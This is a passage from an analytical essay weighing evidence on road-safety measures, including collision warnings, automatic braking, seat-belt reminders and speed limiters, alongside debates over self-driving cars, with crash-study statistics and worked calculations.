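In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told senators that other rich countries have reduced their road deaths over the 15 years in which American deaths rose. He said he could not hail a robotaxi in Toronto, Sydney or London, "But I can cross the street." Driving in the United States, he says, is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and a resident of South Carolina is ten times more likely to die in a crash than a resident of the United Kingdom.

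These comparisons show that large reductions are possible without self-driving cars, but not which policy made the difference, because countries also differ in how far people drive and how big their cars are. Speed warnings can't explain the gap, because the European Union has required them on all new cars only since 2024, and its lead began long before then.

Zipper argues that even if self-driving cars turn out to be much safer, governments should first buy whatever prevents the most deaths per dollar. He lists protected bike lanes, narrower traffic lanes, roundabouts, speed cameras, limits on the size of pickups and SUVs, better bus and rail service, and speed assistance that restrains the driver. He points to Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher fees for cars and stricter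 enforcement.

He also warns that self-driving cars could increase the amount of driving, as people take longer trips and empty taxis travel between fares. If every car were self-driving and 20% safer, and total driving grew by 30%, crashes would rise:

0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, or 4% more crashes

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the 20% figure. If self-driving cars are only 10% safer, as in RAND's early-launch scenario, 11% more driving would cancel the gain. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes, driving would have to rise to more than five times its current level to do so. Extra driving is therefore a strong objection to self-driving cars that are only slightly safer, but a weak one to cars that are much safer, provided that their record holds on faster roads and for deaths.

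Zipper says that many of his alternatives would cost very little and be "available at lightning speed". That is true of a speed camera, which affects every car that passes it from the day it is switched on, but rebuilding a city's streets or replacing the large SUVs people already own would not be cheap or quick. Cheap measures can also stall for political reasons. The NTSB calls speed cameras a proven countermeasure and has been asking states since 2017 to lift their restrictions on them.

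Court-ordered ignition interlocks have a similar problem. The driver must blow into the device before starting the engine and again at random times during the trip. The Reason Foundation prefers interlocks to a mandate for every car because they are accurate and cost less than $4 a day. But many convicted drivers, perhaps most, never install them. Better enforcement could begin at once and would fix some of that, but it would do nothing about drunk drivers whom the police have never caught.

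Researchers who study driver assistance also want other safety measures alongside it. The AAA Foundation estimated that today's systems could prevent 250,000 US deaths between 2021 and 2050, or 22% of the total. Brian Tefft, the project's principal researcher, said in Streetsblog NYC's *Study: Advanced Tech Could Help Prevent 250,000 Traffic Deaths Over 30 Years* that the technology was no "silver bullet". He thought impaired driving and speeding were the most productive places to start, and recommended wider use of interlocks, along with road design and enforcement.

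### The disputed questions of fact

The four views disagree partly about values, such as how far a car may overrule its owner, but much of the disagreement depends on five questions that evidence could answer.

- Do warnings change what drivers do? The alerts-first view needs them to work on more than the careful. If only attentive people respond, warnings can still help with lapses, such as a drifting car or a forgotten child, but they will do little about drink or deliberate speeding.
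- Is the sensing good enough? Because a false alarm costs more when the car acts on it, poor sensing hurts the case for intervention more than the case for alerts.
- How much safer is self-driving where deaths are concerned? Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, acknowledged to Zipper that the company had not driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.
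- How fast can each measure spread? Alerts and interventions mostly arrive with new cars, while self-driving taxis arrive city by city and need permission, vehicles and customers. Cameras and interlocks don't have to wait for anyone to buy a new car.
- Does one approach hold back another? Zipper fears that promises about self-driving will give politicians an "excuse to dither" over unpopular street changes. Cruz treats equipment mandates as a burden that makes little difference to safety. But Zipper also thinks governments can pursue many measures at once, and so do the clinicians, so the dispute is about what legislators and regulators will do in practice with limited time and money.

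## What crash warnings and seat-belt reminders have achieved

Carmakers have sold forward collision, lane departure and blind-spot warnings for long enough that researchers can study what happened to cars that had them, rather than estimate the effects. Warnings can prevent crashes, but they prevent fewer than systems that also brake or steer. The results are weakest for lane departure warning, which addresses the deadliest crashes of the three.

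### How researchers compare like with like

Simply comparing cars with and without a warning would be misleading, because the cars that have it are newer and their owners may drive more carefully or on safer roads. One remedy is to compare cars that are otherwise the same, as the insurance researchers did. *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (2016) matched Volvo cars by model, model year and whether they had automatic braking at low speeds. But identical cars can still be driven very different distances, and police reports don't record how far each one went.

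The largest US studies get around this by counting a kind of crash that the equipment should not affect. They come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to analyse. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, which MITRE linked to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

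When one car runs into the back of another, a warning or automatic brakes in the rear car might have made a difference, but the same equipment in the front car should not have. The number of times that a group of cars is hit from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much those cars are out in traffic. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) sets out the calculation, which for rear-end crashes is:

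Effectiveness = 1 − (strikes ÷ times struck, for cars with the system) ÷ (strikes ÷ times struck, for cars without it)

Suppose that cars without automatic braking run into another car 500 times and are themselves hit from behind 1,000 times, a ratio of 0.5. Cars with automatic braking run into another car 100 times and are hit from behind 400 times, a ratio of 0.25. The effectiveness is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or 50%. Differences in how many cars each group had or how far they drove don't affect this result. PARTS also adjusts for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

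The method would exaggerate the benefit of automatic braking if cars that have it were hit from behind more often. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that PARTS tested this by using the vehicles' actual mileage instead, and that the two methods gave almost the same result for automatic braking, 50% and 48%. The method is less convincing for crashes in which cars run off the road, because these tend to happen on fast rural roads, whereas rear-end crashes happen in traffic. Newer cars also crash less for reasons unrelated to any one feature, and by 2020 so few lacked automatic braking that PARTS had to estimate this trend from older cars and subtract it.

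PARTS data show which systems the factory fitted but not whether they were on at the time of the crash, so the PARTS figures already include the benefit lost when drivers switch systems off. In the formula for deaths prevented, these figures represent effectiveness multiplied by the share of time the systems are switched on. Multiplying by that share again would count the loss twice.

The carmakers in PARTS sell the systems it studies, and its members make decisions by consensus, so its results should be read with some caution. However, the government pays for the work, and several of the published results are unflattering.

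### Forward collision warning and automatic braking

Forward collision warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27% in the IIHS study described earlier. The reduction was 16% in PARTS's 2022 study of model years 2015 to 2020, according to the group's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024). In both studies, cars that also braked automatically had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars with neither system. The warning alone achieved between a third and just over half of the reduction from both systems together.

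These may be the last good estimates of what the warning does alone. PARTS did not repeat the analysis in 2025 because so few newer models have the warning without automatic braking. Every car in its data with automatic braking also had the warning, so when a car avoided a crash, nobody can tell whether the driver braked in response to the warning or the car braked by itself.

Automatic braking has improved, reducing rear-end crashes by 46% in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. It works less well in heavier vehicles, on wet or icy roads, in the dark and on bends.

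In PARTS's injury study, automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49% overall, by 55% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury, and by 42% for crashes in which someone was killed or seriously injured. PARTS suggests that the last figure is lower because the worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems are not designed to handle. It also tried to estimate the effect on fatal crashes alone, but there were too few for a stable result, so even the best-proven crash-avoidance technology on the market lacks a reliable estimate of how many deaths it prevents.

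In August 2026 the partnership looked for conditions in which the systems might be falling short. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that cars with automatic braking made up a larger share than expected of rear-end crashes on bends, on wintry roads and with older drivers at the wheel. These shares don't measure effectiveness, because automatic braking could prevent many crashes on ice and cars with it would still be overrepresented there if it prevented even more on dry roads. PARTS presents the result as a guide to where carmakers should look for improvements.

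IIHS found that automatic braking able to recognise pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27%, while PARTS, which also counted cyclists, found a reduction of about 9%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, PARTS estimated a 10% reduction, with a plausible range of 1.5% to 18%. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reported that US pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11% in the first half of 2025, but the state highway safety officials who compiled the figures did not say why.

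Insurance data show a similar pattern for combinations of systems. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2025) compared Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023 with different packages of features. The smallest package had automatic braking and a collision warning, and larger ones added lane departure warning, then steering correction, pedestrian detection and other features. The larger packages cut claims by up to 39%, according to Axios.

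The warnings can't be credited with much of that. Lane departure warning came in the same package as adaptive cruise control and automatic high beams, so nobody can separate its effect from theirs. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* points out that the larger packages also had more advanced versions of the technologies.

### Lane departure and blind-spot warnings

Researchers disagree most about lane departure warning. The IIHS study that Khan and colleagues cited, *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates*, found 11% fewer crashes of the relevant types, and 21% fewer of those crashes with injuries, after adjusting for driver characteristics. It concluded that equipping every US passenger vehicle with a warning as good as those it studied could save thousands of lives a year.

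PARTS found that cars with only the warning had run-off-road crashes 2% less often than cars without it, and run-off-road crashes with moderate or worse injuries 5% less often. Neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero. Insurance claims have not fallen either.

Part of the difference may come from which crashes each study counted. IIHS included sideswipes and head-on collisions, while PARTS looked only at single cars leaving the road, because police reports did not show which of two colliding cars had drifted. Drivers in single-car crashes may be more likely to be asleep or drunk, and so unable to respond. The rest may come from drivers turning the warning off. If only 57% had it on, as IIHS observed at dealerships, a measured reduction of 5% would mean about 9% among those who used it, still far below 21%.

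Cars that steer themselves back into their lane had 5% fewer road-departure crashes overall and 9% fewer that caused moderate or worse injuries. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, PARTS found a clear reduction only when the car also kept itself centred in the lane, and the plausible range was wide, from 1% to 21%. Using records of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, NHTSA estimated that models with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road departure, with a range of 2% to 42%. Steering correction probably does save lives, but these ranges are too wide to support a single figure.

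Blind-spot warning has a better record but addresses a much smaller problem. Mueller reports that it reduced lane-change crashes by 14% and also lowers insurance claims for injuries and for damage to other vehicles. But Khan and colleagues calculated that it is relevant to only 150 fatal crashes a year.

The table shows the main results alongside the severity of each kind of crash. The severity figures are calculated from PARTS's crash counts for cars without the system.

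| Kind of crash | Share that kill or seriously injure someone | Warning alone | Warning with braking or steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 1% | 16% to 27% fewer | About 50% fewer |
| Leaving the road, no other vehicle involved | 5% | 2% fewer, which may be chance | 4% to 5% fewer |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 32% of those with any injury | No estimate | 9% to 27% fewer |

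Warnings do best in the crashes that are least likely to kill, so totals of crashes prevented flatter them.

### The German insurers' study

The newest European evidence is *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in August 2026 by UDV, the accident research arm of the German insurers' association. UDV examined 3,027 crashes from 2011 to 2022, each of which injured someone and cost at least €15,000. In 2,562 of them no car had automatic braking, in 160 every car had it, and in the other 305 some cars had it and others did not.

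Collisions with a vehicle that was moving ahead or waiting made up a quarter of crashes among cars without automatic braking and 12.5% among cars with it. These figures are shares of crashes, so they do not show that the risk halved. As UDV notes, a crash database cannot contain the crashes that automatic braking prevented, so they cannot be counted directly.

Suppose that cars without automatic braking have 100 crashes, of which 25 are rear-end collisions and 75 are not. Two quite different things could bring the rear-end share down to 12.5%:

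- Rear-end collisions fall from 25 to about 11, and the other 75 crashes stay the same.
- Rear-end collisions stay at 25, and other crashes rise from 75 to 175.

The shares alone don't distinguish these possibilities. The first is far more plausible and would mean a fall of 57%, close to the American estimates. But that figure depends on the assumption that automatic braking leaves other crashes unchanged, and the two groups of cars differed in other ways. Among the cars in collisions with oncoming traffic, for example, 93% of those with automatic braking also had stability control and 66% had lane support, compared with 66% and 2% of those without automatic braking.

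Comparing shares of collisions can also make a system look harmful. Collisions in which another car had suddenly cut in made up 9% of two-party rear-end collisions without automatic braking and 20% with it. The share is higher with automatic braking because the system is better at preventing ordinary rear-end collisions than those caused by cut-ins.

The numbers are also small, since 12.5% of 160 crashes is only 20. In its detailed results, UDV describes the drop in ordinary rear-end collisions as a tendency that is not yet statistically confirmed, but in its conclusion it calls the drop statistically significant. The first description seems right for ordinary rear-end collisions as a whole. The drop was statistically significant for rear-end collisions at junctions, which fell from 13% to 2% of two-party crashes.

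UDV drew weaker conclusions about blind-spot and lane-keeping systems because drivers can switch them off or ignore them, and the files did not always show whether the system had been active. If a car with a lane-keeping system drifts off the road, the system may have failed or the driver may have turned it off. UDV also had only 13 relevant crashes among cars with blind-spot systems and 16 among cars with lane-keeping systems, so it did not test either for statistical significance.

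The share of crashes that happened while overtaking was no lower among cars with blind-spot systems, and UDV thinks drivers may ignore the warning more often when they have decided to overtake. In at least half of the motorway cases, the drivers were taking risks, such as swerving across several lanes or overtaking on the right, which is illegal on German motorways. A light in the mirror is unlikely to stop these drivers. Lane departures made up about 7% of the crashes that cars caused in UDV's database but 43% of the deaths.

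### Nuisance alarms, habituation and switching off

Annoyance is the main reason drivers turn warnings off. Some warnings are false alarms. Others are correct but useless, such as a warning about a car ahead that is turning off when the driver behind has already seen it and is slowing down. Engineers call these useless warnings nuisance alarms, and better sensors alone will not remove them, because the system does not detect what the driver has noticed.

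Crashes are so rare that most alarms are bound to be unnecessary. US police reported about 6.2 million crashes in 2024, and Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. With just under two vehicles in the average crash, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, or once in 25 years at 12,000 miles a year. A warning that sounded needlessly once a month would give about 300 needless alarms for each of those crashes.

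Drivers who hear hundreds of beeps that need no action tend to react more slowly or stop reacting at all, which psychologists call habituation. This is harder to observe than drivers switching a warning off, because a driver who no longer notices a warning may well leave it on. The share of cars with a warning switched on is therefore an upper limit on the share of drivers who respond to it.

In IIHS's 2016 observations at the dealerships of seven carmakers, front crash prevention was on in 93% of cars and blind-spot warning in nearly all, but lane systems were on in only 52%, according to HLDI. Drivers were more likely to leave on lane systems that vibrated than ones that beeped.

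In the 2023 observations, the lane warning was on in 57% of cars that had only that feature, and much more often in cars that also had steering correction. Mueller reports that 76% of the latter had both features on and another 11% had only the warning on. The systems in those cars may be more accurate, or drivers may tolerate a warning more readily when the car also does something useful.

UDV recommends that blind-spot and lane-keeping systems stay on whenever the car is moving. This would stop drivers from switching them off, but could make drivers more likely to ignore annoying warnings. UDV seems aware of this risk. It notes that frequent, unwanted warnings make drivers less willing to accept a system, and it recommends pairing blind-spot warnings with active intervention.

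### Seat-belt reminders

The seat-belt reminder may be the best argument for systems that warn drivers without intervening. An unbelted driver can keep driving, but with a light and a sound that most people would want to stop.

Seat-belt reminders could still reach many people who do not buckle up. In 2022, about 91.6% of people in front seats and 81.7% of those in rear seats wore a belt, according to NHTSA, but roughly half of the people who died in passenger vehicles that year were unbelted. Few other groups this small account for so many deaths, although some of these people would have died even with a belt, and people who do not buckle up are also more likely to be speeding.

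Until recently, the federal standard required a seat-belt reminder only for the driver's seat. NHTSA's new rule adds the rear seats and strengthens the reminders in front. The front-seat requirements were to apply to new vehicles from September 2026 and the rear-seat requirements from September 2027, but those dates have since been delayed. NHTSA estimates that the rule will save about 50 lives and prevent more than 500 injuries a year once fully in place.

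Fifty lives is about 0.13% of US road deaths in 2024. The estimate covers only what the new rule adds, not what existing reminders already achieve. It is also a forecast, which depends on how many more people will buckle up. The gap of ten percentage points between front and rear seats is weak evidence that reminders work, because state laws and people's habits also differ between front and rear.

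The way the seat-belt reminder works is a stronger argument for it. Fastening a belt takes a couple of seconds, and the driver can do it at any time, whereas a forward collision warning leaves very little time to react. The buckle sensor only has to detect whether the belt is fastened, so it is seldom wrong. Putting the belt on is usually the easiest way to stop the noise, although a determined person can buckle it behind their back. Once the belt is on, it protects its wearer without further attention. A drunk driver who buckles up only because of the chime still benefits if he runs off the road an hour later, when a lane warning might not help him.

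### What separates warnings that work from those that do not

The driver's condition probably matters most to how well a warning works. Forward collision warning works moderately well because many drivers who are about to hit the car in front are awake and sober but have briefly looked away, and they know what to do once they look up. Lane departure warning has to rouse people who may be asleep, and the motorway drivers in the German study did not want to be warned.

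Timing and accuracy probably also affect whether drivers leave a warning on. A typical blind-spot system lights a small symbol at the mirror, where the driver looks before changing lanes, and may sound an alarm only if the driver signals while another vehicle is there. Nearly everyone leaves it on, probably because it is unobtrusive until it is relevant. A lane warning that beeps whenever a driver cuts a corner or moves over to pass a cyclist will sound far more often than needed.

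A warning's effect also depends on how drivers can make it stop. A seat-belt reminder normally stops when the person buckles up. Drivers can stop a lane warning by steering back, but they can also turn it off in a menu, as they can many speed warnings. If that is easier than obeying the warning every time, many people will turn it off, and those who need it most often have the most reason to.

Warnings prevent more crashes when the car can also act if the driver does not. In the American data, adding automatic braking to a collision warning at least roughly doubled the reduction in rear-end crashes. Few drivers switched the combined system off, which suggests most did not find it a nuisance.

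## Speed warnings and speed limiters

Most drivers who break the speed limit can see their speed on the dashboard, and many speed on purpose. It is therefore harder for a speed warning to change what drivers do than for a collision warning, because drivers often already know they are speeding. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) can either warn drivers or limit the car's speed, and researchers have tried both on public roads. There is good evidence that limiters cut speeding, but less evidence that warnings do, especially the short beep that European rules allow.

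### How the car finds the limit

A car can get the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map of speed limits, or both. A camera can read a temporary sign at roadworks, but not a sign hidden behind a lorry or a tree. A map can include the limit for a road with no signs, but it goes out of date, and the software can mistake a motorway slip road for the street beside it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out what the equipment must achieve:

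- The car must recognise ordinary numbered signs and update the limit within two seconds of passing them.
- It must also handle signs without a number, such as one marking the end of a motorway, after which the country's default limit applies.
- On a test drive on public roads, it must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road (urban, rural and motorway).

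Carmakers decide whether the car uses the camera or the map when the two disagree. A sensible rule would be to use the limit from a sign the camera has just read, then return to the map at the next junction. If the car cannot find a limit, it must show the driver that it has none, and it must put a question mark beside any estimate it displays. It can ignore limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, and assume the most common case, so a lower limit that applies only in school hours may never appear. Carmakers that rely on a map must supply free map updates at least once a year for seven years.

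### What the car does above the limit

The EU applied the rule to new models from July 2022 and to every new car sold from July 2024. According to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*, carmakers can choose among four responses:

- a flashing light followed by a sound
- a flashing light followed by a vibrating accelerator pedal
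- an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot
- speed control, in which the car reduces engine power to hold itself at the limit

The sound is the gentlest of these. If a driver is doing 65 km/h in a 50 km/h street (130% of the limit), the light must start flashing within 1.5 seconds and the sound must follow after three seconds. At 52 km/h the sound starts after six seconds. In both cases it stops after five seconds at most, to avoid annoying the driver. The car need not warn again until the driver drops below the limit, releases the accelerator and presses it again, resumes cruise control, or enters a road with a lower limit. Someone who holds a steady 65 km/h for ten minutes may therefore hear only five seconds of beeping. A seat-belt reminder that worked like this would probably persuade far fewer people to buckle up.

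A pedal that only pushes back against the driver's foot can do so for up to 20 seconds. Speed control has no such time limit, but the driver can override it by pressing the pedal harder. Speed control then stays off until the car is back at the speed limit, the driver has taken their foot off the pedal for more than six seconds, or the speed limit falls. With a stiff pedal, the driver can still speed but has to push against it to do so. The regulation treats this as a kind of warning, while IIHS counts it as active ISA.

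Drivers can switch off any of the four, but the system must come back on each time they start the car.

The United States has no such rule. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed what 19 carmakers sold there and found that five included some form of speed assistance as standard in the 2023 model year. About two-thirds of the available systems only informed or warned the driver, and some only displayed the speed limit.

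### How speed affects deaths

A faster car travels further before its driver reacts, takes longer to stop and hits harder. According to GHSA, a car travelling at 23 mph kills about 10% of the pedestrians it hits, and one travelling at 40 mph kills about 50%. These figures understate the danger of higher speeds because they count only people who are hit, and more drivers would stop in time at 23 mph.

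The best-known rule for estimating the effect on a whole road is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed. It relates deaths to the mean speed of traffic:

Deaths after ÷ deaths before = (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)⁴

If mean speed falls by 5%, deaths fall by about 19%, because 0.95⁴ is about 0.81. Injuries vary with a lower power of speed, so they fall by less.

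Rune Elvik, a Norwegian researcher, later pooled many studies and estimated a power of about 4.6 on rural roads and motorways but only about 3 in towns, where the evidence was much less certain. With those values, a 5% cut in speed would prevent about 21% of deaths on fast roads and 14% in towns. He has since argued that an exponential curve fits better. On that curve, slowing traffic by 5 km/h reduces deaths by the same percentage whatever the starting speed. A 5% cut therefore prevents a larger share of deaths on a motorway, where it amounts to 5 or 6 km/h, than on a city street, where it is about 2.5 km/h.

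All of these versions use the average speed of all traffic. They work well for a lower speed limit or a new camera, which slow many drivers at once. They work less well for speed assistance, because a limiter may slow only the fastest drivers.

### Trials of warnings

The largest trial took place in four Swedish towns from 1999 to 2002. Several thousand people drove for more than a year with different types of speed assistance, some that warned them and some that intervened. According to IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), speeding violations fell with every type. In an American trial, NHTSA recruited people who often sped and gave them a warning whenever they went 8 mph over the limit. They spent much less time above that threshold with the warnings than before.

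These results are encouraging, because habitual speeders are the people most likely to ignore a chime, but the American drivers had volunteered to have one. GHSA reports that the improvement largely disappeared once researchers turned off or removed the systems, both in European trials of warnings and limiters and in American trials with young drivers and repeat offenders. So the warning does not appear to teach people to drive more slowly, and it has to stay on for as long as someone owns the car. For young drivers, warnings worked better when parents also saw reports of their driving.

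In a 37-week study of 200 long-haul truck drivers, those who received in-cab warnings and coaching from a safety manager sped less than those who received neither. The most frequent speeders improved most, though speeding continued. It is hard to know how much private motorists would improve without a manager reviewing their speeding.

None of these trials tested the European beep. Before the EU adopted the rule, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, pointed out in its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)* that no researcher had tried a delayed sound warning anywhere, even in a simulator. ETSC also cited a 2020 study in which drivers rated sound as the most annoying form of speed assistance. According to the European Commission, participants in the consultation on the draft raised the same two doubts, about whether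 the sound would work and how irritating it would be. The final rule kept the sound as one of the four options. The Swedish results may carry over to it, but there is no strong reason to assume that they do, because the sound is brief by design.

### Trials of limiters

New York City has run the largest American trial of speed limiters. Its Department of Citywide Administrative Services (DCAS), which manages more than 28,700 vehicles, fitted devices to about 500 of them, including school buses, dump trucks and sedans. The device compares the vehicle's position with a map of speed limits and stops the vehicle from accelerating to more than a set margin above the limit, but it does not brake. Drivers cannot turn it off, but a dashboard button suspends it for 15 seconds for emergencies or merging with fast traffic.

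For most of the trial, the device acted at 11 mph over the limit. State law lets speed cameras ticket drivers at that margin, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026).

Yahoodik and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center, compared 270 vehicles with the limiter to 270 without it, matched as closely as possible by make, model, year and city agency. They looked at the 60 days before and after each device was activated. New York traffic often makes speeding impossible, so they counted only the time when a vehicle was moving at 5 mph below the limit or faster, about a fifth of all driving, and measured how much of that time it spent more than 11 mph over the limit.

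| Posted limit | Speed at which the limiter acts | Time over that speed, before | Time over that speed, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 36 mph | 0.70% | 0.35% | 50% less |
| 35 mph | 46 mph | 13.56% | 4.86% | 64% less |
| 50 mph | 61 mph | 5.38% | 0.98% | 82% less |
| All roads | 11 mph over | 3.17% | 1.14% | 64% less |

Press accounts of the trial mention reductions of 64%, 50% and 82%. As the table shows, the first is the average for all roads, and the other two are for the city's ordinary streets and its fastest roads. Over the same period, the time spent at these speeds rose by about 10% in vehicles without limiters. Allowing for that rise, the limiter cut the time spent at these speeds by about 67%.

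The reported 64% drop in speeding covers only time spent more than 11 mph over the limit. Drivers spent as much time as before at speeds up to 11 mph over, where the device does nothing. In its press release, DCAS (2024) described the result more broadly as a 64% fall in "speeding incidences," and Streetsblog NYC wrote that city employees had reduced their speeding by that much.

The limiter was therefore weakest where pedestrians are most at risk. It let drivers reach 36 mph on a 25 mph street, and a pedestrian hit at 36 mph is several times as likely to die as one hit at 25 mph. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest setting the margin at 20% of the limit, which would cap drivers at 30 mph on that street, or reducing it to 5 or 6 mph on city streets.

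City employees also rarely drove this fast. If they slowed by 5 mph for the 2% of the counted time that the limiter removed, their mean speed over all the counted time would fall by about 0.1 mph. For traffic averaging 30 mph, that would mean a little over 1% fewer deaths under the power model. This estimate is probably too low, since the most extreme speeds cause far more than their share of deaths, but it shows that a 64% cut in severe speeding is by itself a poor measure of lives saved.

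DCAS also fitted limiters to vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. Among 130 of them, the time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49% in the first month. There was no comparison group, and vehicles picked for a bad record tend to improve somewhat anyway, because a run of bad weeks ends or a bad driver leaves. The same problem affects the finding that the worst half of the vehicles improved most often. Still, a drop of about half in one month is larger than chance would normally produce.

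Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that drivers in the first 50 vehicles used the override to disable the speed cap hundreds of times. The city was still satisfied enough with the results to expand the programme, and in September 2026 Government Fleet, a trade magazine, reported a mayoral order moving speed assistance towards standard equipment on city vehicles.

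London's results are similar. Its transport authority has required limiters on new buses since 2019, and by August 2024 about half of the fleet, some 4,500 buses, had them. On the two routes it studied, the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 15% to 1% and from 18% to 3%. These figures count any driving over the limit, so they are in one way more impressive than New York's.

Bus drivers and city employees have to accept the limiters their employer installs. The trials show that limiters work when people cannot turn them off, as in a fleet vehicle or the car of a repeat offender under a court order. The trials provide much weaker evidence about family cars with limiters that drivers can switch off.

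Volpe's newer study covers private companies, but its evidence is weaker. For *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues spoke with managers of 13 fleets. Only eight had used limiters, and a ninth was about to. All eight managers reported less speeding. One said speed-camera tickets had dropped from 6–8 a week to one in nine weeks, and another estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by about 30%. IIHS, which published the study, repeats the 30% estimate in *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) and attributes it to one carrier.

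These are managers' reports about systems they had chosen, with no comparison fleets. Companies that tried limiters and gave up may also have been harder to find. The interviews are more useful for learning what goes wrong. Seven of the fleets had trouble with the map, for example when a truck on a motorway slip road was held to the limit of the street alongside. Most managers said they could have such errors fixed within a day. Drivers in all but one fleet disliked the device at first, and a very small number at two companies quit over it, but complaints faded as drivers got used to it.

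### The effect on crashes

These trials are too small to show whether limiters save lives. Americans drive about 90 million miles for each road death. By October 2024, New York's vehicles had covered 2.9 million miles with the limiter on, a distance that would involve about 0.03 deaths at the average rate. The estimates of lives saved are therefore calculated rather than observed in trials.

Yahoodik and colleagues list several estimates of the effect of speed assistance in their New York evaluation. A Dutch study estimated that it could reduce deaths by 21%. An EU-funded project covering six countries projected 19% to 28% fewer deaths if buyers chose whether to have it, and 26% to 50% fewer if governments required it, with greater gains from limiters than from warnings. A British study estimated that speed assistance could prevent a third of crashes on 70 mph roads. The ranges are wide because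 the effect depends on how many cars have the equipment, what form it takes and how many drivers leave it on. The lower figures seem more relevant to a rule that lets carmakers choose an audible warning instead of a limiter.

The European requirement should eventually provide a real test, but it is still early, because the rule has covered all new cars only since July 2024 and most cars on European roads are older. EU road deaths fell by 2% in 2024 and by 3% in 2025, but the rule cannot account for much of that. According to ETSC (2026), the Commission has committed to a 2027 evaluation of its vehicle-safety law, which includes speed assistance.

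Even then, the effect of speed assistance will be hard to isolate. The EU made several other driver-assistance systems compulsory in the same package, so a car with speed assistance is likely to differ from an older one in many other ways. Researchers also cannot use the method that worked for automatic braking, because it relies on a type of crash that the equipment does not affect, and speed affects nearly all types. The most promising approach may be to compare new cars whose makers chose a warning sound with similar cars whose makers chose a stiffer accelerator pedal or speed control.

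### How often the car has the wrong limit

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published a test of three cars that it had driven for more than 4,500 miles. It scored them in two ways. The first is the EU's method, the share of the distance over which the car showed the correct limit. The second is the share of limit changes at which the car had the new limit right, allowing it two seconds to respond. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

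| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three would pass the EU's 90% test, including a car that was wrong at one change in four, because the test scores by distance. For example, suppose a 10 km drive has a new limit every kilometre. A car that misses three of the changes and needs 300 metres to correct itself each time is wrong for only 0.9 km, so it scores 91% by distance but 70% by changes.

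The second score matters more to the driver. Someone who passes ten changes of limit on the way to work would see two or three mistakes in the MG and about one in the BMW. Mistakes at a change can also be the more dangerous ones, since limits often drop at the edge of a village or before roadworks, and a car that keeps its old speed for a few hundred metres may pass a school. The distance score is still useful because it shows that most errors are short, so a driver would not spend long stretches with a false warning.

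Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that when the Tesla showed the wrong speed limit, it was usually 10 mph out, whereas the BMW was much further off. At times the cars displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. These errors are irritating when the car only warns the driver, but a car that uses the limit to set its own speed may brake or accelerate hard for no reason.

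Three cars are a small sample. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports Thatcham's estimate that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The other 90% could do better or worse, and British roads may be easier or harder to read than others. But the test shows that the EU standard allows systems that make frequent errors, and Thatcham wants regulators to add a score for limit changes. Al-Ani thinks the pass mark should probably be 90%, which only the BMW would have reached.

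Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, has toughened its test of speed assistance. Until 2025 it checked these systems on a route of about 100 km, and on that basis rated the MG's "adequate". According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, from 2026 its testers drive each model for 2,000 km in at least three countries, using lidar, radar and cameras to establish the true speed limit at every point. Carmakers care about their stars, so the tougher test may improve the systems sooner than a change in the law would.

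### Whether drivers leave it on

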